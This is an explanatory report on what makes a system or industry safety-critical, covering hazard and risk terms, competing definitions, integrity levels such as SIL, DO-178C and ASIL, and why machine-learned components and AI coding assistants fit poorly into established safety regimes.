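# What counts as a safety-critical industry, and why the definition matters for deploying AI

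## Hazard, risk and the other terms of safety engineering

Engineers and regulators call something "safety-critical" if it can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment, when it goes wrong. Standard examples are flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and radiation therapy machines. Whoever makes or runs such a thing usually has to test it, document it and answer to an inspector in ways that the maker of a photo editor does not. People also speak of safety-critical industries, which always include aviation and nuclear power, but there is less agreement about the others. Companies now use AI in many of these industries, so it matters which applications the label covers.

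### Two tools in one hospital

Suppose a hospital buys two AI tools. One scans patients' records for early signs of sepsis, an extreme immune reaction to infection that damages tissue and organs. The other predicts which patients will miss their appointments and rearranges the clinic's schedule around them.

At least 350,000 American adults a year die in hospital after developing sepsis, and each hour of delayed treatment can cut survival by 8 percent, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. If a tool misses a case, a patient may die. The FDA (2024), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, set requirements for such tools in its order on Sepsis ImmunoScore, which uses up to 22 values from a patient's record to sort the patient into one of four risk groups. The maker must test the software on a representative set of patients, with test data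 separate from the training data, and report how often it is right and wrong, including for subgroups. It must also show what happens when inputs are missing or slightly off, supply a hazard analysis, and demonstrate that clinicians can read the output correctly. After the sale it must keep measuring how the tool performs in real use. Clearance can take more than a year. The FDA received the submission for a rival tool from the company Bayesian Health in March 2025 and cleared it on 30 April 2026, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026).

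The scheduling tool's maker doesn't have to prove anything to the FDA, because US law excludes software for the administrative support of a hospital from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Step 2*, a page that helps software makers work out whether the law covers their products, lists appointment schedules and billing among the exempt uses.

The FDA's order uses the terms "devices" and "classes" rather than "safety-critical", but its sorting serves the same purpose. The sorting is imprecise, because a scheduler that keeps pushing back a heart patient's appointment can also do harm, and no regulator will have checked for it. Enforcement also lagged behind the rule. The trade outlet MedTech Dive noted in 2024 that hospitals were already using sepsis tools that the FDA had never reviewed. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) now makes it clear, at least on paper,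 that software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm is a device.

### From harm to risk

Most safety standards take their basic vocabulary from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for standards writers usually known as Guide 51. All of this vocabulary can be illustrated with a chemical plant vessel in which a reaction gives off heat and cooling water carries it away.

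Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. For the vessel, this could mean burned or poisoned workers, a wrecked building or a contaminated river. Some regulators define harm more broadly. OPSS, the UK's product safety office, also counts economic loss.

ISO/IEC defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", which could be the hot chemicals themselves. Nancy Leveson, the engineer whose work shaped much of modern system safety, defines it more narrowly as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her definition to AI. Under her definition, the hazard is the state in which the reaction makes heat faster than the water removes it, rather than the chemicals. This is more useful to a designer, who often cannot do without the chemicals but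 can try to keep the vessel out of that state.

An accident is an event in which a loss occurs, as when the vessel vents and the vapour reaches someone. Guide 51 has no entry for "accident". It uses "hazardous event" for an event that *can* cause harm, so venting over an empty yard is a hazardous event but may not be an accident.

Severity is how bad the harm would be, and risk combines severity with the probability that the harm occurs. ISO/IEC split the probability into the chance of the hazardous event, people's exposure to it, and their chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vessel vents once in 100 years, that somebody is within reach a tenth of the time, and that a person within reach fails to get clear half the time. The yearly probability of an injury is then

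1/100 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/2,000.

Engineers can reduce risk by changing any of its factors. A fence that cuts exposure tenfold lowers the figure to 1 in 20,000 without changing the hazard. A less toxic solvent reduces the severity of the harm but not its probability. ISO/IEC put design changes that remove or reduce the hazard first, followed by guards and protective devices, and then warnings and instructions, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions.

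Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and a tolerable risk is one that society accepts in a given context. So nothing is absolutely safe, and ISO/IEC prefers the term "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee study from the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, points out that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service, and that the Wright brothers accepted much more risk than any passenger would today. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, which means that a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

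### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Reliability is the probability that something does what its specification requires, for a given time under given conditions. It is different from safety, though engineers often treat the two as one. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) uses an accident at a chemical reactor in England to show why they should be kept separate.

A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should leave every control where it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified. By coincidence, it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a trickle. The reactor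 overheated, and the relief valve lifted and released the contents into the atmosphere.

No component failed, so a reliability analysis, which starts from component failures and works upward, would have found nothing. Once somebody saw the problem, the fix was simply to open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

A system can also be safe but unreliable. A controller that shuts the reaction down at every doubtful reading would ruin batch after batch, but nobody would get hurt. This works only where stopping is safe. Leveson notes that a nuclear plant can fall back on shutdown, while an aircraft in flight often cannot. Extra reliability can even make a system less safe. For example, a tank built to withstand more pressure may do more damage when it bursts.

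Dobbe repeats Leveson's general lesson that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". This is logically correct, but it understates how much reliability has helped some industries. Commercial aircraft makers set a reliability target for each component and fix whatever caused the last accident, and their safety record is excellent. Leveson explains that aircraft designs change slowly, so the lessons of past accidents still apply. She adds that accident rates rose on the aircraft that introduced computerised flight controls and displays. Reliability is therefore a decent proxy for safety in mature designs but a poor one in new designs, which include most uses of AI.

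Security is protection against people who intend damage. An attacker who could forge that low-oil signal would send it just after the catalyst went in. Probabilities that engineers derive from random faults mean little when someone chooses the timing. Some security failures, such as the theft of the plant's customer list, don't affect safety, but others lead directly to an accident. For this reason, the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, gives security its own part in the case for a safety-related system. Machine learning gives attackers another way to cause failures. The National Academies reproduce a photograph of a school bus that an image recogniser classified as an ostrich after a change to the pixels too small for the eye to notice.

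"AI safety" is a broader term than any of these. In public debate it includes privacy, fairness, inequality and much else, whereas the National Academies limit "safety" to physical harm to people, property and the environment.

### Function, system, organisation, industry

People attach "safety-critical" to four different kinds of thing, and a good many arguments about AI come from sliding between them.

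The smallest is a function, a single task such as cutting off the catalyst when the vessel gets too hot. Engineers give each function an integrity level, which sets how dependable it must be. The next largest is the system that performs the function, including the vessel, sensors, computer, valves and operators. The National Academies define a safety-critical system by what its failure or malfunction can do, and the definition engineers usually cite, by the computer scientist John Knight, is similar. The English reactor failed as a whole although every part of it worked, so "failure" in these definitions has to mean failure of the whole system.

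An organisation can be safety-critical because its decisions keep the system safe or let it gradually become unsafe. Leveson describes a US rocket programme whose managers cut back safety engineering once launches had become routine. Their risk analysis covered only problems that had occurred on earlier flights. They rated one software constant a low risk because it had never caused trouble, but in 1999 an error in it helped put an $800 million satellite into a useless orbit. Examining the rocket alone would not have revealed this weakness in how the programme managed risk.

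"Safety-critical" is least precise when applied to a whole industry. Nearly everyone would call chemical processing safety-critical, but a chemical company's payroll software is not. The National Academies also count fire suppression systems and traffic lights as safety-critical, and these are found in ordinary office buildings and towns. A law on "AI in safety-critical industries" could therefore cover the payroll software but not the office sprinklers, depending on what its drafters meant by the phrase.

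### What a safety regime consists of

A safety regime is the set of rules that applies once something is labelled safety-critical. The FDA's terms for sepsis tools are a small example. Larger regimes combine technical standards, product certification, operator licences, inspections, and a duty to report incidents. Under most regimes, engineers follow a sequence similar to the one set out by the National Academies: identify the hazards, estimate the risks, choose a measure against each, write the measures as requirements, build the system, check it against the requirements, and monitor it in service. The details vary because the industries developed separately. Aviation and nuclear power developed under close government control, while the chemical industry, as Leveson recounts, based its methods largely on insurers' needs and still calls the subject "loss prevention".

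Many regimes also require a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In a safety case for the vessel, the main claim might be that it cannot vent while anyone is near. Smaller claims about the cooling, the cut-off and the fence would support it, each backed by test results or calculations. Because the argument covers only a given use, it may no longer hold if the chemicals change, even though the vessel is the same. Official certification does not prove that a system is safe either. Leveson quotes an interview with the head of the US aviation regulator after a faulty baggage door caused a DC-10 to crash near Paris. Asked how he could still consider the door safe, he replied, "Of course it is safe, we certified it."

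### Why machine learning fits badly

Nearly every step in that sequence depends on a specification, a written statement of what each part should do that someone else can use to check the part. A learned component has no such document. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the component's outputs roughly match a set of examples, and, as the National Academies observe, those examples are its only specification. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete.

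The bad rule that caused the English reactor accident was written in the requirements, so an engineer could find it, work out what it did at the wrong moment and replace it. If a learned controller had held the water back, engineers would have had no written rule to examine or replace.

A component can also learn the wrong thing from examples. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. They also describe a common problem in medical imaging, where a system trained on data from a university hospital has a higher error rate at a hospital that treats mainly veterans or rural patients. Ideally the component would detect cases unlike anything in its training data and hand them over to something else. But the detector for unfamiliar cases is usually learned too, and engineers cannot check before deployment whether the unfamiliar cases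 they tested it on resemble the ones it will encounter.

The National Academies compared the 97.0 percent accuracy of an image recogniser from 2019 with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is loose because the recogniser's accuracy is measured per photograph, while standards usually state error rates per hour of operation. Image recognition has also improved since then. But even a recogniser that was right 99.9 percent of the time would be wrong once in a thousand images, which is a million times more often than one in a billion.

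Testing alone cannot close a gap of that size. If failures come at a constant rate, showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one per billion hours takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Engineers never tested conventional software to that standard either. They argued that it met the standard on the basis of specifications, simple designs, independent backups and sometimes mathematical proof. The National Academies report that methods of proof do not scale to large neural networks, so verification has to rely on testing. Learned systems therefore lack several of the grounds that engineers relied on for conventional software, and testing is not enough to replace them.

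The usual answer is to make the surrounding system safe rather than rely on the learned component to be safe. A car can carry radar and lidar in case the camera misreads the road. The IET suggests a protective layer of fixed rules that stops an AI component from acting outside safe limits. For the vessel, this could be a plain thermostat that cuts off the catalyst regardless of the learned controller's output. This works well where a simple rule can recognise danger and the system can reach a safe state. It helps much less with the sepsis tool, whose worst error is failing to flag sepsis in a patient who looks well. If a simple rule could catch that patient, the tool would be unnecessary. For that tool, the FDA asked for measured performance against goals that the maker can justify clinically, and for continued measurement once the tool is on the wards. It did not set a figure like one in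 a billion or ask for a written account of what the model should do with every patient.

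## Safety-critical systems defined by what their failure can do

Most engineers who define "safety-critical" start by asking who or what would be hurt if the system went wrong. In *Safety Critical Systems*, a short conference paper from 2002, Knight thought this intuitive notion "actually works quite well". It does for a pacemaker or a flight computer, but it works less well for an AI coding assistant, or for a camera system that performs exactly as its makers measured and still misses a pedestrian. The usual definitions disagree about these last two cases because of seemingly minor differences in wording.

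### The main definitions

On Knight's best-known wording, a system is safety-critical if its failure could kill people or do serious damage to property or the environment.

Ian Sommerville, who wrote the university textbook *Software Engineering*, instead calls a system safety-critical if it must never harm people or their surroundings, whether or not it conforms to its specification. His definition appears in a chapter excerpted in O'Reilly's *Safety-critical systems*.

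Leveson's work starts from the hazard, a system state that can lead to a loss. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, combine her concepts with earlier definitions. They call a system or a single function safety-critical if its wrong or mistimed action, together with surrounding conditions, might contribute to a hazard or an accident, or fail to limit the effects of either.

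The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires a more direct link between failure and harm. As Whitford quotes it in a tutorial, a function is safety-critical only if its failure or incorrect operation will "directly" result in a severe mishap.

| Definition | Harms that count | Must something fail? | How close must the link to harm be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Death, property and environmental damage, in one wording economic loss | Yes | Any link, including through design tools |
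| Sommerville | Harm to people and the environment | No | Direct (primary) or through another system (secondary) |
| Diemert and Weber, after Leveson | Any loss, including death, property damage and pollution | No, a wrong or mistimed action is enough | Contribution is enough |
| MIL-STD-882E, in Whitford | Mishaps in the two most severe categories | Failure or incorrect operation | Direct |

Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, traced engineers' disagreement over definitions to communities that had grown up separately. The dependability community, which built computers that had to keep running, defines failure as any departure from the service a system should deliver, and safety as the absence of catastrophic failures. Safety engineers start outside the system, with the events that must not happen, and work back to the hazards that could cause them. Security specialists worry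 mainly about secrets leaking, and after that about someone altering information or blocking access to it, so they can consider a system critical even if it could never injure anyone. Rushby also covered a real-time tradition, which is concerned with whether results arrive on time.

One of his examples, taken from Leveson, shows how much a program's initial state matters to safety. A program in a nuclear plant's protection system compares a series of readings with their limits, marks those beyond the limit as "tripped", and shuts the reactor down if certain combinations have tripped. The obvious design begins with every reading untripped and checks them one by one. But if the program stalls halfway, it never examines the remaining readings, and the reactor may keep running when it should stop. A safety engineer would begin with every reading tripped and clear each one only after checking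 it. A stall then shuts the plant down unnecessarily, which is unreliable but not unsafe.

Someone from the dependability tradition would count that needless shutdown as a failure, while a safety engineer would probably accept it as a side effect of protection. Rushby thought the dependability approach suited flight controls, which have to keep working, and safety engineering suited weapons, where the aim is to prevent a specific event such as accidental release.

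### Which harms count

Knight gives three versions of the definition. The abstract lists loss of life, property damage and environmental damage. The introduction replaces property damage with "substantial economic loss". The body of the paper widens the test to any consequences that somebody has determined to be unacceptable. If a fault stops a bank's payments for a day and hurts nobody, the payment system is probably not safety-critical under the first version, but it is under the second. Under the third, the answer depends on who decides what is unacceptable. Sommerville's definition excludes the payment system because it mentions only people and the environment.

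Even if financial loss is excluded, counting property damage makes the category much broader. Knight's examples of safety-critical failures include the losses of the Mars Climate Orbiter, the Mars Polar Lander and an Ariane 5 rocket, none of which killed anyone. There is now a similar case involving AI. In December 2025 the Perseverance rover drove 210 metres across Mars, and two days later another 246 metres, on routes planned with Anthropic's Claude models. According to IT Brand Pulse's *First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, engineers first ran the plans through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. A bad route could have wrecked a very expensive machine but could not have hurt anyone, so whether this was a safety-critical use of a language model depends on whether property counts.

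*Safety-III*, Leveson's 2026 paper on healthcare, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. The system's stakeholders decide which losses are unacceptable, so there is no fixed list. This allows for the fact that a space agency and a hospital want to prevent different things. The definition suits a project team, which can write down its losses on the first day and design against them.

Letting stakeholders choose which losses count works much less well for a regulator. Two hospitals could buy the same AI tool, name different losses, and disagree about whether it was safety-critical. The people most exposed to a system may also have no say in the list. A law needs to name harms that an outsider can check, so most safety laws name death and injury first, though some newer AI laws add harm to people's rights.

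### Harm without a fault

Suppose a car's vision model finds 199 of every 200 pedestrians in testing, and the maker accepts this figure. One night the model misses a man in a dark coat pushing a bicycle across the road, and the car hits him. The camera was working, the processor ran the code correctly, and the model did what its training had led it to do with an image like that, so it isn't obvious that anything failed.

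If failure means departure from a specification, a system whose specification tolerates one miss in 200 has not failed when it misses at that rate. Rushby reported the objection that the dependability approach's definitions therefore left no room for a system that operates correctly and is still unsafe. He described a possible reply, that some requirements are real even though nobody wrote them down. "Do not run people over" is surely one of those. But "failure" then means little more than a bad outcome, and engineers may discover the unwritten requirement only after an accident.

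The hazard-based definitions cover the case more easily. A car that is heading for a person and is not going to brake is in a hazardous state, whatever the cause. Sommerville's wording also covers the case, because it applies whether or not the system conforms to its specification.

The car industry's main standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken wire, corrupted memory or a software bug. In 2022 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), to cover hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. A vehicle has SOTIF when there is no unreasonable risk from gaps in the designers' specification, limits on the system's performance, or reasonably foreseeable misuse.

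In the case of the man with the bicycle, the specification might have a gap because nobody had decided how the car should treat a person pushing a bicycle. The car might also have a performance limit, such as a camera that cannot distinguish a dark coat from a dark road. ISO 21448 calls the circumstance that exposes such a weakness, here the darkness, a triggering condition. A driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to be driving well enough is an example of foreseeable misuse.

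Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For known hazardous scenarios, they can improve the model, add a radar, or forbid automated driving at night. Nobody can list the unknown ones, so the team has to search for them with road tests, simulations and deliberately strange situations, then argue from the results that the remaining risk from them is small enough. This approach suits a learned component fairly well, since its weaknesses are not written down anywhere. But the standard does not set an acceptable rate of missed pedestrians, so the manufacturer still has to justify its rate of one in 200.

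RVS's *What is System Safety* doesn't require a fault. It uses "safety-critical" for any system that may cause an accident in normal or abnormal operation, such as a car at ordinary speed when another vehicle suddenly appears on a collision course. This definition is so broad that it would include almost anything heavy that moves.

The test stays usable because it takes the setting into account. Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but only the first shot is safe. Similarly, the vision model that missed the pedestrian could sort holiday photographs without endangering anyone. "Safety-critical" therefore describes a system in a particular use, and no one can tell from the model alone whether the label applies.

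### How direct the link must be

Sommerville divides safety-critical software into two kinds. Primary safety-critical software is embedded in a machine as its controller, so a malfunction can make the hardware injure someone. His example is the software in an insulin pump. When secondary safety-critical software fails, it causes a fault in another system, which may include people and procedures, and that fault has safety consequences.

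London's ambulance dispatch system belongs in the secondary group. On 26 October 1992, the ambulance service switched the whole city from manual to computer-aided dispatch in one step. As demand rose, the system more or less stopped working, and many ambulances went out very late. The software controlled no machinery, but Knight saw good reason to think that people died or were injured because of the failure.

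Knight extends the chain further, to the tools engineers use for design. He considers a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, safety-critical if the product it helps to build is. The same applies to the software that structural engineers use to analyse a bridge. In 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned nuclear plant operators that users had reported 150 errors in two such analysis programs. The commission didn't know how plants had used the programs in their safety analyses. This is typical of errors in tools, which can remain in a finished design long after people have forgotten which tool produced it.

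Other definitions include less of the causal chain. The word "directly" in MIL-STD-882E seems to exclude most design tools. Diemert and Weber look at systems that adjust themselves, such as a delivery robot in which one part drives and another changes the driving part's settings to suit the pavement. They apply the test for safety-criticality only to the driving part, because only that part acts on the world, but they still want engineers to analyse every change of settings for safety. Careless readers of a narrow definition may miss that a component outside the safety-critical category can still need safety analysis.

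A definition also has to cover systems that fail to stop harm they didn't cause, such as a fire alarm that doesn't sound or a sepsis tool that misses a patient. The phrase "failure could result in death" includes these systems if read broadly. NASA's criteria for safety-critical software include them explicitly, covering software that controls or mitigates a hazardous condition or limits the damage, as well as software that causes or contributes to one.

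### AI assistants that write safety-critical code

An engineer might use an AI assistant to write part of the software for an infusion pump or a flight computer. The assistant never runs inside the product, but it is still safety-critical by Knight's reasoning about compilers, and Sommerville would class it as secondary safety-critical software. Under MIL-STD-882E it would probably not be safety-critical, because an error would have to get past the engineer and a review and into the finished product before it could cause harm.

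Many developers of embedded software, the kind that runs inside devices, already use AI. Design & Development Today's *Report Details AI and Security Gaps for Embedded Software* describes a survey of these developers by the security company RunSafe, in which 80.5 percent used AI tools and 83.5 percent had put AI-generated code into production systems. The products included medical devices, cars and energy equipment. RunSafe sells security for such software, so it has an interest in finding a lot of risky code. Oddly, more respondents had shipped AI-generated code than were using the tools, though some may have stopped using them. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* adds that about half the respondents described their use of AI as moderate and more than a quarter as extensive. The survey is decent evidence that the practice is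 common, but it does not show how much of the code performs safety functions.

Evidence on the quality of the code comes mostly from the car industry. Car makers follow MISRA rules, which forbid constructions in the programming languages C and C++ that tend to cause errors. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) tested models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 and found that their C++ did not reliably comply. Those models are now far behind the best, so the result is mainly of historical interest. *Generation and Verification* (October 2026) still finds that coding assistants fall short of such standards. The assistant it describes comes with a separate tool that lets developers run the same rule checks that the AI agent runs on its own output. In these projects, someone has to review every change, trace it to a requirement and check it against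 the coding rules before it goes in. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of medical-device or flight software.

Code that passes the rule checks can still be dangerous. The program that opened the catalyst valve before the water valve at the English chemical reactor could have satisfied every coding rule, because the mistake was in its requirements. An AI assistant that faithfully implements a bad requirement will likewise produce dangerous code that follows the rules. *Culture Clashes* (2026) points out that engineers can now use language models for almost all tasks in developing a safety-critical system, which would include drafting the requirements and the tests as well as the code. If one model does all three, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding as the code and fail to catch it.

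Aircraft makers worried about shared errors long before AI. The Boeing 777's flight control computer has three channels, each with three lanes. Knight notes that the lanes in each channel use different processors and different compilers, so a fault in one compiler should not affect them all. If separate teams wrote redundant software with the same AI assistant, they could lose some of that protection without noticing. Rushby reports that in several experiments, independently written versions of a program did not fail independently, so even human teams provide less protection than designers assumed.

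Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a developer must "qualify" any tool that replaces or automates a step if nobody verifies its output, whatever the tool is called. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is trustworthy for its job.

This is sensible, but it relies entirely on the checking. A compiler normally gives the same output for the same input, so a developer can study it once and rely on it afterwards. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, so a study of one version of an assistant may not hold for the next. In the slides *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the embedded software company Wind River, doubts that qualification designed for predictable tools suits AI, whose results are probabilistic. The rules are still in draft. In June 2026 ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison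 of markets views* (2026), from a workshop on Linux in safety-critical products, listed a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and a joint European and American aviation standard on AI, due at the end of the year.

Whether an application is labeled safety-critical can still determine what a project may do. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* recommends that projects use AI only in applications that are not safety-critical unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented AI safety case. NASA defines AI systems broadly enough to include those that generate code. A team that wants to write flight software with an AI coding assistant needs an approved safety case first if writing the software counts as a safety-critical application. If only the finished software counts, the team can start today and rely on its normal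 reviews.

### Possible harm and likely harm

Nearly all these definitions use "could" or "might", and none gives a minimum probability. Read literally, they cover almost everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spreadsheet error has a 1 in 100 chance of sending a delivery to the wrong hospital, that the mistake has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving a ward without a drug, and that the shortage has a 1 in 100 chance of killing a patient. The chance that the error kills someone is

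1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

That is small but above zero, so the spreadsheet's failure "could" result in death. A longer chain would make the number smaller but never zero.

Knight accepts a fairly broad reading of the definition. He argues that a long loss of the telephone network would kill people who could not call an ambulance, and he would also include the computers behind banking, water and electricity, as well as many systems that only carry information. He concludes that far more systems are safety-critical than one might expect, and that the number keeps growing. One could as easily conclude that his test no longer distinguishes safety-critical systems from others. Knight also reports that safety-critical development takes so much time and effort that many future systems will be impossible to build that way. If he is right, the full safety regime can't be applied to every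 system in such a wide category.

Most definitions lack the natural remedy, a probability threshold, for a good reason. A team needs the label at the start of a project, because the label decides how to build the system, and at that point the team can judge severity much better than probability. Before any code is written, it is clear that a reactor might melt if its shutdown system doesn't work, but it is much harder to tell how often the software will fail. Rushby found no objective way to derive a reliability figure for software from the methods that developers use to keep faults out. According to course notes from CCSU (a university in Connecticut) on Sommerville's chapter, the probabilities engineers give to hazards "tend to be arbitrary".

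The shutdown system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor shows that software's reliability can be hard to measure even after the software exists. The system had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Knight, it had over 70,000 lines of code and more than 650 microprocessors, and it passed only 48 percent of its test cases. For many of the rest, nobody could work out whether it had passed, so nobody could yet have supplied the precise number that a threshold requires.

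A threshold is also difficult to apply because the probability of harm depends on the protections. A well-protected system might fall below it and lose the status that required those protections. A long run without accidents is weak evidence that the risk is low. Leveson warns that people can believe the risk has fallen when only their perception of it has changed, and that the resulting overconfidence can increase the risk.

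These are strong arguments for judging severity first, but "could" still needs a limit, because with enough imagination nearly any failure can lead to a death. A written list of hazards provides a practical one. In Rushby's air traffic control example, the hazard might be two aircraft coming within two miles of each other horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. An engineer can then ask whether each piece of software could help cause that hazard. The radar display clearly could, but the payment system in the controllers' canteen could do so only through a long, contrived chain of events. Someone still has to decide which chains to rule out, but the list and the reasoning are on paper, where a reviewer can challenge them. Engineers consider probability later, when they grade how much protection each function needs.

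### Safety-related, mission-critical and business-critical

The meaning of "safety-related" depends on the standard. In MIL-STD-882E, it is a milder category than "safety-critical" and covers items whose mishaps would have only minor consequences, while "safety-significant" covers both groups. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial control and protection systems, uses "safety-related" for any system that performs a safety function, including one whose failure could kill hundreds of people. RVS uses "safety-relevant" for a system that could contribute to accidents with other systems, which is close to Sommerville's secondary class. A buyer who reads that an AI product is "only safety-related" should therefore ask which standard the seller is using.

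A mission-critical system is one whose failure defeats the purpose of an undertaking. Planning Perseverance's route was mission-critical, whether or not damage to property counts as a safety loss. A business-critical system is one whose failure would cause its owner heavy financial losses, such as the software that keeps a bank's customer accounts. These two labels describe what the owner stands to lose, while "safety-critical" also covers losses to people who have no stake in the business. One system can be all three. If an airliner's flight controls fail, passengers may die, the flight doesn't arrive, and lawsuits may bankrupt the airline.

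The goals of mission-critical and safety-critical systems can also conflict. A company that calls its AI system mission-critical usually means that it must stay available, and will pay for backups and fast repairs. For a safety-critical system, the right response to doubt may be to stop. Diemert and Weber remark that the safest delivery robot is the one that never leaves the garage, but such a robot would be useless to a delivery company.

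## Grading each function by integrity level

A chemical plant may have hundreds of functions whose failure could hurt someone, and they don't all need the same effort. Standards therefore use a scale instead of a yes-or-no label. Engineers grade each safety function by how much they rely on it, and the grade determines how often the function may fail and how strictly they must develop it.

### The four safety integrity levels

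The best-known scale comes from the industrial standard IEC 61508. It runs from safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1) to SIL 4, and each step up cuts the permitted rate of dangerous failures tenfold.

The limits on failure take two forms, depending on whether a function is called on more than once a year. A shutdown system may sit idle for years, so engineers limit the chance that it fails when needed. Railway signalling works all the time, so they limit its dangerous failures per hour.

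| Level | Chance of failing on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

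The bands have sharp cutoffs. In one example, *IEC 61508 Context*, a set of engineering notes, assigns SIL 3 to an emergency shutdown system that must reduce risk 10,000-fold, although that figure is exactly on the border with SIL 4.

Figures like these suit hardware, because engineers can count how often a given type of valve sticks. Software doesn't wear out, and its failure rate is much harder to estimate, so for software the grade mostly determines how the team has to work. A draft of the standard's software part (IEC, 1997) rates techniques at each level as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. Writing the requirements in formal mathematics, for instance, is neutral at SIL 1, recommended at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommended at SIL 4. Manufacturers turn such tables into rules for their customers. *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university course text (Lundteigen,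 2026), describes an industrial controller whose maker allows one graphical programming language up to SIL 2 but not at SIL 3.

The grade also determines how independent the assessor must be. According to a guide for assessors from The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, an independent person is enough at SIL 1, SIL 2 requires an independent department, and SIL 3 and 4 require an independent organisation. If one piece of software performs functions with different grades, developers must build all of it to the highest grade unless they can show that the parts don't interfere with each other. The same rule covers parts with no safety function. An AI assistant that summarises alarms, running on the same computer as a SIL 3 shutdown function, would count as SIL 3 software until someone separated the two.

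### Working out a grade

Take the chemical vessel again, with invented numbers. Suppose the reaction would run out of control 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years, and that without protection somebody would be badly hurt each time. The company tolerates such an accident 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. The automatic shutdown has to make up the difference, so the highest acceptable chance that it fails when needed is

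0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002.

That is two failures in every 1,000 demands, which falls in the SIL 2 band.

The equipment the company buys has to meet the calculated probability of failure as well as have a SIL 2 certificate. A shutdown function that fails on 0.008 of demands is also within SIL 2, but it would allow 0.05 × 0.008 = 0.0004 accidents a year, four times the tolerable rate.

Now suppose the vessel also has a relief valve that vents safely into a closed tank and stops nine out of ten runaway reactions from hurting anyone. The shutdown function then has to deal with only 0.005 dangerous events a year, and the limit becomes

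0.0001 / 0.005 = 0.02.

This is SIL 1. The hazard hasn't changed, and nor has the shutdown function, but the engineers now rely on it less.

The tenfold credit is valid only if the two layers fail independently. If the second layer were an alarm that shared a thermometer with the shutdown function, one broken thermometer could disable both.

AI can affect this calculation without being part of the shutdown function. A company might install a learned controller that runs the reaction hotter to get more product, so the vessel needs its shutdown 0.2 times a year instead of 0.05. Without the relief valve, the limit falls to 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005, which is SIL 3. The shutdown function is unchanged, but it now needs better hardware, stricter development and an assessor from outside the company. A learned detector of early warning signs could lower the grade. If engineers credit it with a tenfold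 reduction, it becomes a protection layer, and they need evidence that it achieves that reduction.

### Aircraft and car levels

Aviation and the car industry have scales of their own, with different inputs.

| Scale | Grades, lowest to highest | What sets the grade |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | How much risk reduction the function must provide |
| DO-178C, for airborne software | Level E to Level A | The worst effect on the aircraft that a software error could contribute to |
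| ISO 26262, for cars | QM, then ASIL A to ASIL D | Severity, exposure, and how well people can control the situation |

The safety assessment for aircraft software first sorts failures by their effects. A "catastrophic" failure would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people, and software that could contribute to one is Level A. Level B covers "hazardous" failures, which may kill or seriously injure a few people. Level C covers "major" failures, which considerably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload. Level D covers failures with minor effects, and Level E covers those with none. DO-178C requires developers to meet 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C, 26 at Level D and none at Level E.

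The same severity categories set probability limits for the aircraft's systems. A major failure is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion. These limits don't apply to the software by itself. A developer who has met all 71 objectives has followed a demanding process but hasn't measured a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours.

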